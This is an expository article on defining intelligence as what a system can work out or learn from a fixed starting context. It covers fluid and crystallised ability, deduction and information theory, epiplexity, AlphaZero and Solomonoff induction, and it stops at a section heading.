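# Intelligence measured from a fixed starting context, and how it differs from knowledge-based performance in language models

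## How intelligence differs from knowledge and performance

In everyday speech, "intelligence" covers both what someone knows and how well they think. Some definitions from psychology and computer science separate the two, treating intelligence as how much a person or machine can work out, or how fast it can learn, from a fixed starting context. The starting context is everything it can use when a task begins: built-in assumptions, stored knowledge and the material in front of it. The distinction has become more important in practice with language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They have absorbed far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so a good answer alone doesn't show how much the model worked out and how much it already knew.

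Suppose two students, Anna and Ben, have had the same schooling, and each spends an hour with the same textbook on a subject that is new to both. Afterwards, Anna can solve problems that the book never works through, while Ben can only repeat its examples. Most people would conclude that Anna is more intelligent, at least at this sort of thing. A third student, Clara, then beats both of them in the exam because she got the answers a week earlier and learned them by heart. We can't tell from her mark whether she is more or less intelligent than Anna.

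The example supports the claim that comparing intelligence requires holding the starting context constant. Giving two people the same book and the same hours doesn't quite achieve that, because the starting context includes what they already know. If Ben had once taken a course in a neighbouring subject, he and Anna would still start unequal. The result also depends on the context used in the test. Ben might come out ahead with a different book, so a general ranking would need many books.

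Performance is how well a system does on tasks, whatever the source of its success, and by that measure Clara wins. A skill is the ability to perform well at one kind of task, such as solving quadratic equations. Knowledge is the facts and procedures a system has stored from earlier experience. It includes declarative knowledge, which Warne (2025) describes in *Crystallized Intelligence* as knowledge that people can put into words, such as the instructions for a family recipe. Experience is whatever a system takes in while it learns a task, such as pages, worked problems or practice games. A system's prior is what it brings to a task before any experience of it. Anna's prior for a chemistry book includes the algebra she learned at school and whatever she was born with.

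### Deduction, induction and abduction

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) distinguishes three kinds of inference, any of which could count as "working something out". In a deduction, the truth of the premises guarantees the conclusion. For example, if all metals conduct electricity and copper is a metal, then copper conducts electricity. An induction rests purely on observed frequencies. If 96 per cent of Flemish college students speak both Dutch and French, and Louise is a Flemish college student, then she very probably speaks both. Abduction picks the hypothesis that best explains the facts. If Tim and Harry had a terrible row, but someone has just seen them out jogging together, the best explanation is that they have made up.

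Writers often use "deduction" for deduction, induction and abduction alike. Sherlock Holmes does too, although most of his inferences are abductive. This usage is somewhat misleading here because the three kinds of inference respond differently to extra information. A valid deduction stays valid however many premises one adds. The conclusion about Tim and Harry, however, is no longer justified once we learn that they are former business partners with money still to sort out. A larger starting context can therefore overturn inductive and abductive conclusions as well as add new ones, and two people with different background knowledge may read the same page, draw opposite conclusions and both be reasoning well.

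Anna probably uses all three in her hour. She applies a theorem to a new case (deduction), guesses from five worked examples that a method usually succeeds (induction), and suspects a misprint when the answer at the back of the book makes no sense (abduction). Strict deduction alone would be of limited use to her in most subjects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*, deduction cannot support a weather forecast, explain why a car broke down or discover the genotype of a new virus. Learning is broader than any of these inferences. It is a lasting change in what a system can do as a result of experience, and it need not involve explicit inference, as when someone learns to ride a bicycle.

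### Fluid and crystallised intelligence

Psychologists have drawn a similar distinction since the 1940s. In 1943, Raymond Cattell divided adult mental capacity into fluid and crystallised ability. Fluid ability is a general power to see relations between things, whether familiar or new. Crystallised ability consists of "discriminatory habits long established in a particular field", which were first built up through fluid ability but no longer require insight. Brown (2016), in *Hebb and Cattell*, examined the letters of Cattell and Donald Hebb and concluded that Cattell had taken Hebb's idea of intelligence A and intelligence B and renamed it. Hebb thought that producing a better response for the first time may take intellectual power, while continuing to produce it may not.

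Hebb arrived at this distinction by testing people after brain surgery. One of them, R.M., had an operation on his right temporal lobe at 22 to stop his epilepsy. At 30 he scored about 1.5 standard deviations above average on language tests, scored below average on mazes and block puzzles, and failed another non-verbal test completely. Hebb remarked that the man's conversation and his score on the Stanford-Binet, the standard intelligence test of the day, could easily have persuaded an examiner that nothing was wrong. One patient is weak evidence, and the surgery may have harmed spatial perception specifically. But the case shows how a fluent, well-informed person can seem unimpaired when a test relies on what he already knows.

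Cattell and colleagues also wrote down what goes into a test score:

P = G + dG + c + t + f + fv + e + K

Here P is performance, G is innate general ability, and dG is the part of that ability that the environment has developed. The term c is how close a person's cultural background is to the test's, and t is familiarity with tests. The term f covers temporary changes in the ability itself, such as those from fatigue, and fv covers temporary changes in the will to apply it. Finally, e is chance error and K is special abilities. The formula has no term for stolen answers, though Clara's advantage would fit best near t.

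Warne's account of knowledge suggests that its effect on a score is more complicated than the plus signs imply. Facts in long-term memory relieve working memory, which holds only a few items at a time, and new information is easier to retain when a person already has a framework for it. On that account, knowledge changes how well people reason, so an examiner can't remove its effect by estimating a fixed number of points and subtracting them. Equalising the starting context makes the subtraction unnecessary.

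Definitions have changed little since Cattell. Scherrer, Breit and Preckel (2024), in *Crystallized Intelligence, Fluid Intelligence, and Need for Cognition*, define fluid intelligence as the deliberate solving of novel problems that cannot be solved from earlier knowledge, and crystallised intelligence as the ability to understand and use knowledge that a culture values. Fluid tests mostly use shapes. In Raven's matrices, for example, the test-taker sees a grid of drawings with one missing and chooses the piece that completes the pattern. Tests of crystallised intelligence use factual questions. Scherrer and colleagues used 64, across 16 areas of the sciences and humanities. They note a consensus that no fluid test is entirely free of the influence of culture and schooling.

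The same question can test either ability, depending on who answers it. John Horn, Cattell's student and collaborator, gave the example of a hospital with 100 patients. An even number of them have one leg and wear one shoe. Half of the rest are barefoot. How many shoes are the patients wearing? Someone with school algebra calls the number of one-legged patients x, notes that half of the other 100 − x wear two shoes each, and gets x + (100 − x) = 100. A child with no algebra may notice that the two-legged patients average one shoe each, just like the one-legged ones, and also reach 100, so an examiner who sees only the answer can't tell which method was used.

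In people, fluid and crystallised ability are correlated. In 1966, Horn and Cattell gave a battery of tests to 297 prison inmates and used factor analysis, a method that looks for a few underlying quantities behind many correlated scores. A 2025 reanalysis, *Horn & Cattell (1966)*, still finds a fluid and a crystallised factor in their data. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Correlations Among Broad Intelligences*, Bryan and Mayer (2020) put the correlation between the two abilities at .77, based on 46 studies and about 51,000 people. That figure is probably too high, because the pool includes correlations that Bryan and Mayer derived from models with a general intelligence factor built in, and including them raised the average across all pairs of abilities from .58 to .65. Even at .77, the two abilities do not share about 40 per cent of their variation.

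Cattell's explanation was that people invest their fluid ability in learning, year after year, and so accumulate knowledge. If so, Anna's advantage over Ben would compound. The evidence is mixed. *Fluid Intelligence and Competence Development in Secondary Schooling* cites large studies and meta-analyses in which fluid intelligence predicts how much pupils gain at school. Scherrer and colleagues tested 341 pupils at selective German schools at the start and end of a school year, and found that initial fluid scores did not significantly predict growth in knowledge. They suspect that a year is too short, since studies that did find the effect often ran for two years or more. Knowledge may also aid reasoning. Warne argues that a stock of concrete examples prompts insight into general principles.

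Fluid intelligence tests may partly measure learning. *The Prediction of Students' Academic Performance With Fluid Intelligence* split students' scores into a constant part and a part that reflects learning during the test. The learning part better predicted their results in mathematics and language.

This link between learning and knowledge is why vocabulary works so well in human intelligence tests. People pick up most words from context, and Warne notes that smarter people need fewer encounters with a word to learn its meaning. So among people who have heard and read roughly similar amounts, a large vocabulary is a sign of fast learning. This inference fails when exposure differs enormously, as it does between a person and a language model. A model with an excellent vocabulary may have needed few encounters with each word or a great many, and we can't tell which from a vocabulary test.

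### Where a language model's abilities come from

A language model begins as a network whose weights are random numbers. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a program runs a very large body of text through the network. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the program adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. To predict well across encyclopedias, computer code and solved equations, the model has to encode many facts and some of the procedures behind the text. For example, a model that can add will better predict the last line of a sum.

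Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model attempts a task many times, and a person, another model or an automatic check, such as running a program's tests, scores each attempt. Training then shifts the weights so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Developers use this stage to make models follow instructions and to improve their reasoning in mathematics and programming. Some of a model's skills therefore come from practice rather than from reading.

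Developers normally freeze a language model's weights after training, but the model can still use new material in its context window, the text it can read while it answers. If a user pastes in the grammar of an invented language, the model can start translating with no change to its weights. The grammar is gone when the session ends, unless the harness, the software around the model, saves some notes. Deep Learning with Python, a widely used textbook, leaves out this use of new material when it concludes from the frozen weights that a deep learning model is a static database, from which people can only retrieve information.

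Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Each token they write becomes part of the context window, so later steps can build on earlier ones, and a longer chain of reasoning uses more computation. We can therefore draw a rough parallel to the psychologists' distinction between crystallised and fluid ability by comparing a system's answers when it has almost no time to think with its answers when it has plenty. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, had a network that could suggest a decent move without searching, but it played far better when it could also search through possible continuations. The network's immediate suggestion is closer to crystallised ability and the improvement from search is closer to fluid ability, though the search relied on the network's knowledge throughout.

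*Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (2025) places language models between "stochastic parroting", or stringing words together by their statistics alone, and human-like reasoning. It argues that models extrapolate from their training data, guided by the context. This fits Anna's case better than Clara's, since extrapolation goes beyond stored answers. The paper also argues that these abilities do not indicate advanced human-like reasoning and will not grow indefinitely with more training. Neither claim follows just from describing models as extrapolating, because people also extrapolate from earlier experience when they solve new problems.

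### Which quantities to hold fixed

The instruction to hold the starting context constant is still too vague to use as a measurement. Anna and Ben had the same schooling, the same book and the same hour, and in a laboratory course the examiner could also have limited how many experiments they ran. These are separate quantities, and a definition may fix some and leave the rest free.

| Held fixed | In the students' case | What the comparison then measures |
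|---|---|---|
| Prior | The same earlier schooling | What each can add to the same background |
| Data | The same textbook | How much each gets out of the same pages |
| Computation | The same hour of thought | How far each gets for a given amount of thinking |
| Actions | The same number of experiments | How well each chooses what to try |

The prior is the difficult one to equalise. If it included Anna's way of thinking as well as her stored knowledge, equalising it would make her and Ben identical, leaving nothing to compare. So any definition that fixes the prior has to separate knowledge from the procedure that uses it. That is already hard with people, and in a language model the same weights hold both.

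A well-known definition by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, quoted in the LessWrong wiki's *Intelligence*, fixes none of the four: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent that already knows its environments can score very well by this definition. The wiki also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's phrase "efficient cross-domain optimization", which counts the resources an agent spends as well as the goals it reaches. Breadth matters in both definitions, so Deep Blue's chess victory over Garry Kasparov doesn't make it more intelligent than Kasparov, who would have beaten it at nearly everything else. A University of Washington discussion of intelligence and time emphasizes computation. It describes a lack of improvement, where a task takes the same time and energy at every repetition with no better result, as a sign of non-intelligence. François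 Chollet, an AI researcher, defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, and corrects for both priors and experience. It remains disputed whether knowledge is part of intelligence.

The ranking of two systems can depend on whether we count data or computation. If one system passes an exam after reading 50 pages and thinking for 20 hours, and another needs 500 pages but only two hours of thought, the first is more efficient with data and the second with computation.

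Measuring a language model's intelligence also requires deciding when the task begins. If it begins when the user's question arrives, the weights are part of the starting context, and the model can be fairly compared only with something that has equivalent knowledge, which no human has. If it begins before pretraining, the starting context includes only the network's design and training procedure, and all the text the model has ever processed counts as experience. In that case, a model that reasons very well from a page in its context window could still rank as a slow learner because of how much text it had to be trained on first.

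## What deduction adds when the premises already fix the answer

Strict deduction is the simplest case in which to hold the starting context constant. The premises guarantee the conclusion, so two people who accept the same premises have the same conclusions available and can differ only in how many they reach. People learn things from proofs and calculations, including, recently, proofs found by language models. This is puzzling because a deduction seems to add no information if the premises already contain its conclusion.

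### The scandal of deduction

D’Agostino and Floridi (2008), in *The Enduring Scandal of Deduction*, trace the puzzle to the usual way of measuring information. The less probable a statement P is, the more information it carries, in bits:

INF(P) = −log₂ Pr(P)

Learning that a fair coin landed heads gives one bit of information. A logical truth, such as "it will rain or it won't", has a probability of 1 and gives none. A conclusion Q follows from premises exactly when "if the premises are true, then Q is true" is a logical truth. That sentence carries 0 bits, so moving from the premises to Q adds no information. A statement gives information by ruling out possible worlds, and the premises already rule out every world that Q rules out.

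In the early 1970s the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka called this problem the "scandal of deduction", after C. D. Broad's remark that the unsolved problems of induction were a scandal of philosophy. Hintikka imagined a clever first-year student asking what logic and mathematics are for if deduction tells us nothing new. Michael Dummett made the same complaint. If deduction told us nothing new, anyone who accepted the axioms of a theory would already know all its theorems, and mathematicians would merely write them down.

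Carl Hempel argued that a theorem is new only psychologically, because we hadn't noticed that our axioms implied it. This is true of people, but inattention doesn't fully explain the novelty, since a computer that never overlooks anything still has to do the calculation. Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that in a suitable notation we could see what follows by looking. For propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if", a truth table does this by listing every combination of true and false. But each additional elementary statement doubles the number of rows, and according to a well-known conjecture no method is fast for all such problems. For first-order logic, which adds "all" and "some", no procedure can decide in every case whether a conclusion follows.

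Hintikka's own solution was to distinguish two kinds of information. Depth information is the usual kind, which deduction never increases. Surface information grows when a proof brings new individuals into the argument, much as a proof in geometry may start by drawing an extra line. D'Agostino and Floridi object that this helps with only some deductions, because all of propositional logic still counts as uninformative, including problems that no computer could finish. *A quantitative approach to semantic informativity* (2014) also calls Hintikka's measure undecidable and therefore impractical, although D'Agostino and Floridi describe surface information as computable.

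### Three owners and three pets

A small puzzle shows what the usual measure leaves out. Dana, Eli and Fay own a cat, a dog and a fish, one each. That allows 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 arrangements, so someone who thinks them equally likely has log₂ 6, or about 2.58, bits of uncertainty. There are two clues:

1. Eli does not own the dog.
2. If Dana does not own the fish, then Eli owns the dog.

| Dana | Eli | Fay | Ruled out by |
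|---|---|---|---|
| cat | dog | fish | clue 1 |
| cat | fish | dog | clue 2 |
| dog | cat | fish | clue 2 |
| dog | fish | cat | clue 2 |
| fish | cat | dog | neither |
| fish | dog | cat | clue 1 |

A perfect reasoner has 0 bits of uncertainty as soon as it has the clues, but a real one has to work through steps. Dana must own the fish, because otherwise Eli would own the dog, which clue 1 denies. Eli then has neither the dog nor the fish, so he has the cat, and Fay has the dog. Someone who stops after the first step still has two arrangements in mind and one bit of uncertainty. Applying clue 1 again removes that bit without any new information.

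The amount of thought needed to reach the answer depends on the method. A full truth table for this puzzle has nine elementary statements ("Dana owns the cat" and so on) and therefore 512 rows. Listing the six arrangements is much quicker, but this method also becomes impractical for larger puzzles. Twenty owners and twenty pets allow about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ arrangements, and a computer checking a billion per second would take about 77 years to finish.

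D'Agostino and Floridi propose grading deductions by whether the reasoner has to suppose something that the premises do not contain, which they call virtual information. The puzzle above requires none. It would if the clues were "if Eli owns the dog, Dana owns the fish" and "if Eli does not own the dog, Dana owns the fish". Dana owns the fish either way, but to work this out one has to suppose first that Eli owns the dog and then that Eli does not, and the clues contain neither supposition.

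On this view, only deductions that use no virtual information, meaning temporary suppositions that go beyond the given information, are truly uninformative. A computer can check these in time proportional to the square of the problem's size. Further levels allow suppositions within suppositions. *A Logic-based Tractable Approximation of Probability* (2022) describes the level k as the number of suppositions a reasoner may nest. Every level is feasible for a computer, though the time needed rises with k, and the levels approach classical propositional logic as k grows without limit.

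This explains why some short puzzles are hard better than it explains why long ones are. A chain of ten thousand easy steps may need no suppositions, yet hardly anyone would see its conclusion at a glance. *Rate-Distortion Theory for Deductive Sources under Closure Fidelity* (2026) uses a measure that fits this case better. A statement's derivation depth is the smallest number of rounds of inference needed to reach it from the premises, where each round applies the rules to everything derived so far. Limiting the number of rounds separates what a reasoner can derive in the time it has from what it could derive eventually.

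### Logical omniscience

Epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge, has a closely related problem. It usually represents an agent as knowing whatever is true in every possible world that fits its information. Any logical consequence of what the agent knows is also true in all those worlds, so the agent knows that consequence too. Philosophers call this logical omniscience. If such an agent learned the axioms of arithmetic, it would immediately know every theorem that follows from them.

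*Two Puzzles About Computation* (2014) connects this principle, which it calls unrealistic but hard to avoid, with the scandal of deduction. The same question of how a result can be informative arises whenever someone queries a database, since the result is a logical consequence of the data. According to the paper, it is circular to answer that the inference was complex until we can say what the inference does for us. The paper suggests that a computation turns knowledge of a program and its input into explicit knowledge of the output. Computation also discards most of the input, which is often useful, for example when someone querying a table only wants to know who owns the dog.

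One response is to give agents a limited reasoning depth. *Depth-bounded epistemic logic* (2023) applies this to the muddy children puzzle. Some children have mud on their foreheads, and each child can see the others' foreheads but not her own. Their father announces that at least one is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether any child knows whether she is muddy. If two are muddy, neither can answer the first time. Each then reasons that if she were clean, the other would have seen no mud and answered at once, so both know by the second question. More muddy children require more layers of reasoning about what the others know, and the paper proves upper and lower bounds on the depth needed. *Semantic Information and the Trivialization of Logic* (2013) describes the ideal agent as one that real agents can approximate ever more closely as their computational resources grow.

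Logically omniscient agents with the same premises know exactly the same things. A definition of intelligence that ignores how much computation deduction takes therefore can't rank agents on it.

### Deductive power at a stated budget

Factoring shows how much computation deduction can take. The number 8,051 completely determines its two prime factors, but finding them by trying primes in order takes 23 divisions, the last of which gives 83 × 97. A 600-digit product of two 300-digit primes also determines its factors, so a perfect reasoner has 0 bits of uncertainty about them, but trying primes in order could take on the order of 10²⁹⁷ divisions. Better methods exist, but RSA, a common encryption scheme, relies on the assumption that none of them is fast enough to factor numbers of this size in practice. Anyone who has the factors can check them with a single multiplication.

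Without a limit on computation, a crude program that tries every possibility would solve any finite puzzle eventually and so equal the best mathematician. Deductive power can therefore be compared only at a stated budget. Let Q be a set of questions that the starting context settles, and B an amount of computation. Then:

deductive power = (questions in Q answered correctly within B) ÷ (all questions in Q)

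This formula is a summary device, not an established quantity with a theory behind it. The score depends on the choice of Q, and easy questions would give everyone a high score. With yes-or-no questions, random guessing gets half of them right, so an examiner would have to deduct points for errors. A system that has memorised the factors of a particular number answers instantly, as Clara did in her exam, so the starting context has to exclude stored answers. The formula also counts correct answers however the system reached them. A correct hunch about a theorem scores as well as a proof, so a high score doesn't show that the system used strict deduction.

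The ranking can also change with the budget. One program might spend its first minute looking for a shortcut while another starts checking cases immediately. The second would lead on small puzzles or after thirty seconds, but the first might be far ahead after an hour. A score at a single budget doesn't show this, so it is better to plot scores against budgets.

### Theories of information for limited reasoners

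The statistician I. J. Good suggested that probabilities should be able to change through thought alone, and called such probabilities "evolving" and later "dynamic". For example, someone who hasn't calculated the millionth decimal digit of pi can reasonably give a probability of 1/10 that it is a 7. After the calculation, the probability is 0 or 1, although nobody has observed anything new. Good applied the idea to chess, where the rules fix the true value of every position but no player can search to the end of the game.

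Evolving probability describes the reasoner's state of mind well, but it doesn't by itself determine what the probability should be after a thousand steps. It also conflicts with the standard axioms, which give every logical truth a probability of 1 from the start. *A Logic-based Tractable Approximation of Probability* formalizes one version with belief functions that approach ordinary probabilities as the permitted depth of reasoning grows. At limited depths, these functions can break familiar probability rules. For example, if A and B can't both be true, a reasoner's belief in "A or B" may differ from the sum of its beliefs in each.

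The physicist Charles Bennett measured the computation behind an object instead. Bennett, in *Complexity in the Universe*, imagines a universal computer running programs that a monkey types at random. Short programs are likelier to turn up than long ones, a weighting that also underlies Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction. Let P(x) be the probability that the computer outputs x and halts, and Pₜ(x) the probability that it does so within t steps. The object x is t-deep with b bits of confidence if

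Pₜ(x) / P(x) < 2⁻ᵇ

In other words, almost all the plausible ways of producing x take longer than t steps. A string of zeros is shallow because a short program prints it quickly. A random string is also shallow, since the best a program can do is copy it out. The second million digits of pi may be deep, though nobody has proved it. They look random and have a short description, but the known short programs for them are slow.

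Logical depth fits the puzzle about deduction rather well. In *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012), Bennett describes a "slow growth law", which says that no fast deterministic process can turn a shallow object into a deep one. Depth is therefore evidence that a long computation has taken place. He also defines the depth of one object relative to another. If an encryption scheme is secure only because breaking it takes too long, the original message is deep relative to the encrypted one. Prime factors would likewise be deep relative to their product.

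The measure is hard to use, however, because one can prove that a deep object is deep with exponential effort, but can never prove that a shallow object is shallow. Depth is also the same for every observer, so it can't express how much a particular reasoner gets out of an object. And because it counts only the work, a long and pointless calculation can produce a deep result that is no use to anyone.

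Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, put the reasoner back in. They start from intercepted enemy messages in code. In Claude Shannon's standard theory of information, these contain a great deal of information about the enemy's plans, because unlimited computation could decode them. An analyst who can't decode them learns almost nothing. So Xu and colleagues specify a set V of predictors that the analyst is able to use, and define the usable information that X gives about Y as

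I(X → Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

where each H is the average surprise, in bits, of the best predictor in V, first without X and then with it. If V includes every possible predictor, this equals Shannon's measure. If V includes only ordinary methods of reading text, decoding a message raises its usable information from about zero to a positive amount. Computation can therefore create usable information, which is impossible on Shannon's definition.

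Across many versions of the pets puzzle with the names and animals shuffled, the clues give 2.58 usable bits to a predictor that can combine them, but only 0.58 to one that can use only plain denials, like clue 1. Usable information is also asymmetric. A limited reasoner can work out the product of two primes from the primes, but may get almost no usable information about the primes from their product.

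An examiner can estimate usable information from samples, with mathematical guarantees, if V is not too complex. But the result depends on V. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that it varies with the predictor's built-in biases and the range of patterns it can express. A more serious objection, from Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, is that the limit covers the work of using a predictor but not the work of finding it, so someone could spend a century building a table of answers and only the lookups would count.

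Finzi and colleagues propose a measure with one time limit T for both. For data X, they look for the program P that runs within the limit and minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The first term is the length of the program in bits, and the second is the average number of bits needed to record what the program fails to predict. For the best program, the first term is called epiplexity and measures the structure that an observer with this budget can extract. The second is called time-bounded entropy and measures the part that looks random to that observer. Well-made pseudorandom numbers have almost no epiplexity and nearly maximal time-bounded entropy for any observer without the secret key, even though a short program produces them.

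One experiment used cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each 0 or 1 and are updated by a fixed rule based on each cell's own state and its two neighbours' states. A language model saw a row of 64 cells and learned to predict the row 48 steps later. Under rule 15, it soon predicted perfectly, and there was little to learn. Under rule 30, it made no progress. Under rule 54, it kept improving slowly, and the estimated epiplexity was high. All three data sets came from very short programs run for the same number of steps, so the same amount of computation can produce almost nothing worth learning or a great deal.

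But high epiplexity does not indicate a more capable observer. In a second experiment with rule 54, some models predicted the final row directly and others worked through the intermediate rows. With little computation, direct prediction did better, using a growing collection of learned patterns as a substitute for computation. Above a certain amount of computation, working through the rows did better, probably because those models had learned the rule itself, and epiplexity fell abruptly. Finzi and colleagues expect such drops to be uncommon with natural data, where more computation usually reveals more structure.

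Epiplexity is also difficult to measure. The simplest estimate adds up how far a model's prediction error during training exceeds its final error. It is usually several times larger than a more rigorous estimate, though the two tend to rank data sets similarly. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) adds that both estimates take too much computation to use as a direct training signal. Structure also may not help with a given task. In one chess experiment, some models learned to predict a game's moves and then its final board, while others learned to predict the board first. The board-first order had higher epiplexity and led to better judgements of who was ahead, but the two groups did equally well on chess puzzles.

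### AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program DeepMind built in 2017 for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), is a good test of these ideas because it started with little more than the rules. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) lists everything else DeepMind supplied. The network's input was arranged in a grid like the board. The program used the typical number of legal moves to set how much randomness it added when exploring, and games that went on too long ended as draws. AlphaZero had no human games to study and no table of piece values.

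AlphaZero's neural network began with random weights. For any position, the network gave a probability for each move and an estimate of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Before each move in training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations of how the game might continue, favouring moves the network rated highly or the search had seldom tried. After the game, training brought the network's estimates closer to the actual result and its move probabilities closer to the search's choices. The improved network guided the search in later games.

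AlphaZero's chess training took nine hours and 44 million games, with 5,000 of Google's AI chips generating the games and another 64 training the network. After about four hours it was stronger than Stockfish, the champion chess program of 2016. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, it won 28 games and drew the rest. It had also found the twelve most popular human openings by itself.

The match between AlphaZero and Stockfish shows why a computation budget needs a stated unit. Both programs had a minute per move, but they ran on different hardware. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish 70 million, but AlphaZero did much more arithmetic per position because it had to run a large neural network. AlphaZero also gained more from extra time, so a comparison at a hundredth of a second per move would have made Stockfish look better.

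Finzi and colleagues point out that the rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes. AlphaZero's training method also has a short description, but the trained network has tens of millions of weights. On the standard definitions of information, the network can contain little more information than the rules, the method and the random choices made during training. A perfect reasoner wouldn't need the network, because a short program could find the best move by playing out every possible continuation. However, that program's running time grows exponentially with the size of the board. Finzi and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero's computation created the structure in its weights. Those weights are probably also deep in Bennett's sense, since the only known short program that produces them is the training itself.

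*Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies epiplexity to markets, raises a possible difficulty. If a learner already has the code of the simulator that generates its data, the epiplexity of the data given that code can fall sharply. AlphaZero had the complete rules of its simulator but still had plenty to learn, because the rules make it easy to generate legal games, while working out from them which side is winning would take an infeasible amount of computation.

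AlphaZero both deduced and learned. It deduced strictly from the rules when it worked out the legal moves in a position or recognised checkmate. When it judged that an unfinished position favoured White, it was generalising from games it had played, which is induction, and the judgement could be wrong even though the rules were right. Silver and colleagues acknowledge such errors and explain that the search averages over many estimates, so the errors tend to cancel. The lasting change in the weights was learning. Yet no observations came from outside, and the rules had fixed the true value of every position before the first game. The whole run therefore counts as deduction in the loose sense of drawing out what a starting context implies.

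AlphaZero's deductive power can be measured only on chess positions where the right answer is known, which excludes most positions. Tables list the best moves for all positions with up to six pieces and for some with seven. An examiner could draw questions from these tables and record how often AlphaZero chooses a correct move at 1, 100 and 10,000 simulations.

How fast AlphaZero learned depends on whether the games it played against itself count as experience. If only outside data counts, it used none. If its own games count, it needed 44 million, about 200 times as many as a person who plays ten a day for 60 years, and looks like a slow learner. One could also count the games purely as computation, since AlphaZero generated them itself. The assessment also depends on whether it covers the training method or a trained network. The method is general enough to master three games from their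 rules, but Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for chess can't play Go well.

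## How much can be inferred from a small amount of data

Observations determine less than the rules of chess, which settle the value of every position. After 2, 4, 6, 8, most people expect 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives the same four numbers for k = 1 to 4, and then gives 58. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) use this example to show that intelligence tests reward a preference for simple rules. The four numbers can't justify that preference. Anyone who expects 10 is making an induction based on a preference for simplicity that is part of their starting context.

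Solomonoff induction is the standard account of what an ideal reasoner would predict from any data. Some writers on superintelligence use it to argue that a tiny amount of data could reveal a lot about the world.

### Solomonoff induction

Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the theory of description length, proposed the method in 1964. It treats every computer program as a hypothesis about where the data comes from, and it has four steps:

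1. Choose a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program.
2. Run every possible program, and keep those whose output begins with the data seen so far.
3. Give each remaining program a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits.
4. Predict each possible next symbol with a probability equal to its share of the total weight.

If M(x) is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with x, then for data made of 0s and 1s

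probability that 1 comes next = M(x1) / (M(x0) + M(x1))

Suppose the data so far is 010101 and only three programs reproduce it. A 10-bit program keeps alternating, a 13-bit program prints only 1s from here on, and a 14-bit program prints one more 0 and then only 1s. Their weights are in the ratio 16 : 2 : 1, so the next symbol is 0 with probability 17/19, or about 89 per cent. If the next symbol is 0, the 13-bit program is ruled out, and the alternating program's share rises to 16/17. In reality infinitely many programs reproduce any data, but the long ones have very little weight.

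*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) presents the method as a combination of Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits and Occam's razor, which favours the simplest. Discarding a program is a deduction, since its output either matches the data or doesn't, but the method is inductive because it also weights the programs that remain.

The choice of weights strongly affects how much a reasoner can infer from the same data. In an example from the *Treatise*, there are a million ravens, and someone has seen 1,000 of them, all black. A method proposed by the philosopher Patrick Maher puts the probability that all million are black at only about 0.1 per cent. Solomonoff induction gives "all ravens are black" a substantial weight from the start because the rule is simple, and its probability approaches 1 as the observer sees more black ravens.

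### The error bound

Let μ be the process that really generates the data, which must be one that a computer could simulate, and let K(μ) be its description length. At each step, take the difference between the probability that Solomonoff induction gives to a 1 and the true probability, and square it. However long the data continues,

total expected squared error ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K(μ)

apart from a small constant. According to *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, Solomonoff published the first bound of this kind 14 years after his original paper. *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) gives the form with one half. The *Treatise* leaves out the half because it adds up the errors for both symbols.

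The proof uses the fact that the true process is one of the hypotheses in the mixture, with a weight of about 2 to the minus K(μ). The mixture therefore gives the data at least that fraction of the probability that the true process gives it, so its total surprise exceeds that of someone who knows the true process by at most K(μ) bits. Pinsker's inequality then limits the squared error to ln 2 / 2, or about 0.347, per bit of extra surprise.

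For a law with a description length of 1,000 bits (125 characters of plain text), the limit is about 347. If every prediction were off by 0.1, the method would reach this limit after about 34,700 predictions, and every later prediction would have to be exactly right. Over a million predictions, the typical error could be no more than about two percentage points. For data with no randomness, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) also gives a limit on the number of wrong guesses of about 1.4 times the length of the program that generates the data, or about 1,400 wrong guesses for a 1,000-bit program, however long it runs.

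These are very small numbers for a method that starts with no knowledge of the subject. But the bound limits the total error, so we can't use it to determine what the method would have inferred by the third observation. It also applies only to predictions, and two laws that predict the same data can both stay in the mixture forever.

### The choice of machine

A program's length depends on the computer it is written for, and any computer can be chosen. If one computer can run another's programs through a translator, descriptions on the first are longer than on the second by at most the translator's length. With a 2,000-bit translator, the 1,000-bit law might take 3,000 bits, and the error bound would rise from 347 to about 1,040. The added length makes no difference in the long run, but with little data it can affect what is inferred more than the data does.

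A designer could even make general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, a very short instruction on the machine, which would give the theory a large weight before any observation. The choice of machine can therefore build in knowledge, which a comparison from a fixed starting context needs to hold constant. The *Treatise* suggests using only "natural" machines, meaning those with a short translator to some agreed reference machine. However, it concedes that nobody has agreed on the reference machine, and that choosing the most natural one would be circular.

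Earlier learning also changes the bound. If a reasoner already has some information y, the bound depends on the length of the shortest program that produces the new process with y as an extra input. A law that takes 1,000 bits to specify from scratch might take only 200 for someone who knows the neighbouring theories, and the bound would fall to about 69. A well-informed reasoner can therefore need much less new data without being any better at induction.

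### Why the method can't be computed

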